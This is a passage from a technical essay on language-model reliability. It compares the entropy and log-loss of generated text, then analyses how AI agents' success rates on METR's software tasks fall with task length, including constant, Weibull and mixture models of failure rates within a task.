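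Theory does not rule out such a rise. Braverman and colleagues prove a limit on the gap, but it becomes useless once the KL per token reaches about 1/H, which is 0.001 nats for 1,000 tokens. Chinchilla's excess is more than 150 times that threshold.

*On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) repeated the measurement on four families of base models with up to 72 billion parameters. Each model continued Wikipedia articles, short stories and solutions to programming problems for up to 1,024 tokens, starting from 128 tokens of human text. The log-loss on human text stayed level or fell slightly with position, while the entropy of the generated text kept rising.

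Increasing model size did little to narrow the gap for prose. In the newer families, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, the gap scaled as the number of parameters to the power −0.13 for prose (articles and stories) and −0.35 for code. At these rates, going from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters roughly halves the gap for prose and cuts it to less than a fifth for code. The older families showed almost no improvement on prose.

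Cao and colleagues explain the difference with a toy model that derails whenever it writes a token that appeared only once in its training data. If the frequency of a token falls with its rank as 1/rank^α, the chance of writing such a token is proportional to m^(1/α − 1) after m training tokens. They measured an α of about 1.5 for the code, so 1,000 times as much data makes derailment ten times rarer. For prose, α was close to 1, and at α = 1.1 the same reduction takes 10¹¹ times as much data. The exponents they measured in real models are fairly close to these predictions, but three datasets are too few to establish the connection.

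Rising entropy shows that the model's own prefixes differ from human ones in a way that affects its predictions. Braverman and colleagues associate it with incoherent text, but it does not measure how many errors the text contains, so it cannot replace the scoring that Sinha and colleagues used to find self-conditioning. A model can also pass the test without resembling the data. A model that gives every token the same probability at every step has an entropy and a log-loss both equal to the logarithm of the vocabulary size.

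When a model's entropy exceeds its log-loss, a small adjustment to the model lowers the loss. The adjustment raises the model's probability for each complete text to the power 1 + a, with a slightly above zero, and rescales the probabilities to sum to one. This lowers the loss because the derivative of the log-loss with respect to a, at a = 0, is the log-loss minus the entropy, which is negative in this case. Braverman and colleagues prove that the best power makes the adjusted model's log-loss and entropy equal. Either the adjusted model lies outside the model class, which is a form of misspecification, or training failed to find it. Applying the adjustment directly is infeasible because the rescaling involves every possible text.

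Lowering the sampling temperature does something similar one token at a time. Cao and colleagues found that temperatures between 0.8 and 0.95 reduced the entropy but raised the log-loss on human text. Instruction tuning had the same two effects, and the largest tuned models had too little entropy. The changes that help models write long, coherent replies also increase their KL from human text, so coherence over a long reply is poor evidence of a small KL.

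Cao and colleagues prove that this trade-off is avoidable in principle. Their procedure lowers the probability of tokens that tend to lead to unpredictable text, and it matches entropy to log-loss without raising the loss. It is impractical because it needs a separate predictor for every position and every token in the vocabulary.

### Success on longer tasks

For an agent that writes software, the task completion rate is a more practical measure. METR, a research non-profit, measures how this rate varies with task length, defined as the time a human expert needs to complete the task. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives each agent a 50% time horizon, the task length at which a fitted curve predicts a 50% chance of success.

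Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation for these curves, namely that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human time. If h is the 50% horizon, the probability of completing a task of t minutes is

P(success) = 2^(−t/h)

This is LeCun's formula with minutes in place of tokens. Under it, doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success, and the 80% horizon is log 0.8 / log 0.5 = 0.32 times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, the 50% horizon was 59 minutes and the 80% horizon was 15 minutes. Ord considered the resulting ratio of 0.25 close enough to 0.32, given the noise in the data.

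A constant failure rate fitted Claude Opus 4.5 much less well. The model's 50% horizon on the original task suite was 4 hours 49 minutes. With a constant failure rate, its 80% horizon would be 93 minutes, but the estimate was 27 minutes.

In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord withdrew the hypothesis that the failure rate is constant. A new analysis had fitted a Weibull curve, exp(−(t/s)^k), to METR's data. Here s sets the time scale, and the failure rate is constant if k is 1 and falls during the task if k is smaller. The fitted k was about 0.37 for humans and about 0.6 for AI agents. A k of 0.6 puts the 80% horizon at 15% of the 50% horizon. Opus 4.5's ratio is 9%, although its fitted k was similar to that of other agents, and Ord could not explain the discrepancy.

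The choice of curve matters most at high reliability. METR's logistic curve fits slightly better than the Weibull curve, and by Ord's account it predicts a 99% horizon twenty times as long. METR does not report 99% horizons, because measuring them would require many more very short tasks.

In January 2026, METR moved to a larger task suite and re-estimated 14 models. Most of the new estimates fell within the earlier confidence intervals (METR, 2026). The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, added in February, is about 12 hours. The estimate for Claude Mythos Preview, added in May, is at least 16 hours, but METR warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. METR notes that the tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring; agents do worse on messier work.

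These success rates cannot isolate the effect of log-loss or of misspecification. Deployed models have gone through reinforcement learning as well as next-token training. They also use tools over many steps, so they can test and fix their code before submitting it. These tasks have no known distribution of demonstrations, so nobody can calculate a KL to compare with the success rate. Even if an agent failed at a constant rate, the cause could be a limited model class, poor optimisation, or a flaw that reinforcement learning introduced.

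### Whether the failure rate falls within a task

Even the claim that the failure rate falls during a task is doubtful, because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. METR estimates GPT-5's 50% horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes. GPT-5 succeeded in every run on about a third of the tasks lasting 90 minutes to 3 hours, failed in every run on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR aims for six runs per task. If GPT-5 had the same constant failure rate on all these tasks, six runs would all have the same result on only 3% to 7% of them.

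Ord noted in a footnote in 2025 that a mixture of easy and hard tasks can make an agent's failure rate appear to fall during a run. Suppose an agent has a constant failure rate on each task, with a half-life of 30 minutes on half of the tasks and 8 hours on the other half. Its overall 50% horizon is then 91 minutes and its 80% horizon is 20 minutes, a ratio of 0.22 instead of the 0.32 that a single constant rate would give. The longer a run has lasted without failure, the more likely it is that the task is an easy one, so the overall failure rate falls.

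*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that if the 80% horizon on METR's logistic curve is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, some mixture of constant failure rates produces the whole curve. Failure rates that rise during each task can also produce it. Opus 4.5's 80% horizon is 9% of its 50% horizon, so its curve is compatible with a constant failure rate on every task, though not the same rate on all of them.

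Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated the difficulty of each of METR's 228 tasks from the agents' results. Estimated difficulty hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes of human time and rose steadily outside that range. If the failure rate per minute of human time were constant, an agent that succeeds on 95% of 2-minute tasks would succeed on only 46% of 30-minute tasks, which does not fit the nearly constant difficulty in that range. For 29% of the tasks, the human time is an expert's estimate, because METR had no valid measurement from people attempting the task.

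Repeated runs of a task give evidence about whether the failure rate changes during the task, which a single success rate does not. If the failure rate stays constant throughout each task, succeeding twice on a task of t minutes is as likely as succeeding once on a task of 2t minutes. This also holds for a mix of easy and hard tasks if the mix is the same at every length. Zhao tested this on METR's data and found that, for the typical model on the larger suite, two successes were about as likely as one success on a task 1.6 times as long. A factor below 2 points to a failure rate that rises during a task.

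The evidence for a rising rate is mixed. Zhao found no model for which the data clearly favoured a falling rate. On the original suite, Zhao ruled out both a constant and a falling rate for all five leading models, even when comparing only runs started at different times. On the larger suite, the same comparison ruled out both for three of the five models with enough data. Among tasks with measured human times, Zhao ruled out both for none of the ten leading models, although that analysis used all pairs of runs. Zhao also reports that AI assistants did much of the mathematics and drafting, which Zhao then checked.

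A factor below 2 could also arise because a task that takes a person twice as long is more than twice as hard for the agent, even if the failure rate doesn't rise during each task. Zhao proposes distinguishing these explanations through repeated runs on several lengths of the same task. Running that experiment on a base model before and after reinforcement learning would also show which part of the failure rate was present after next-token training alone.
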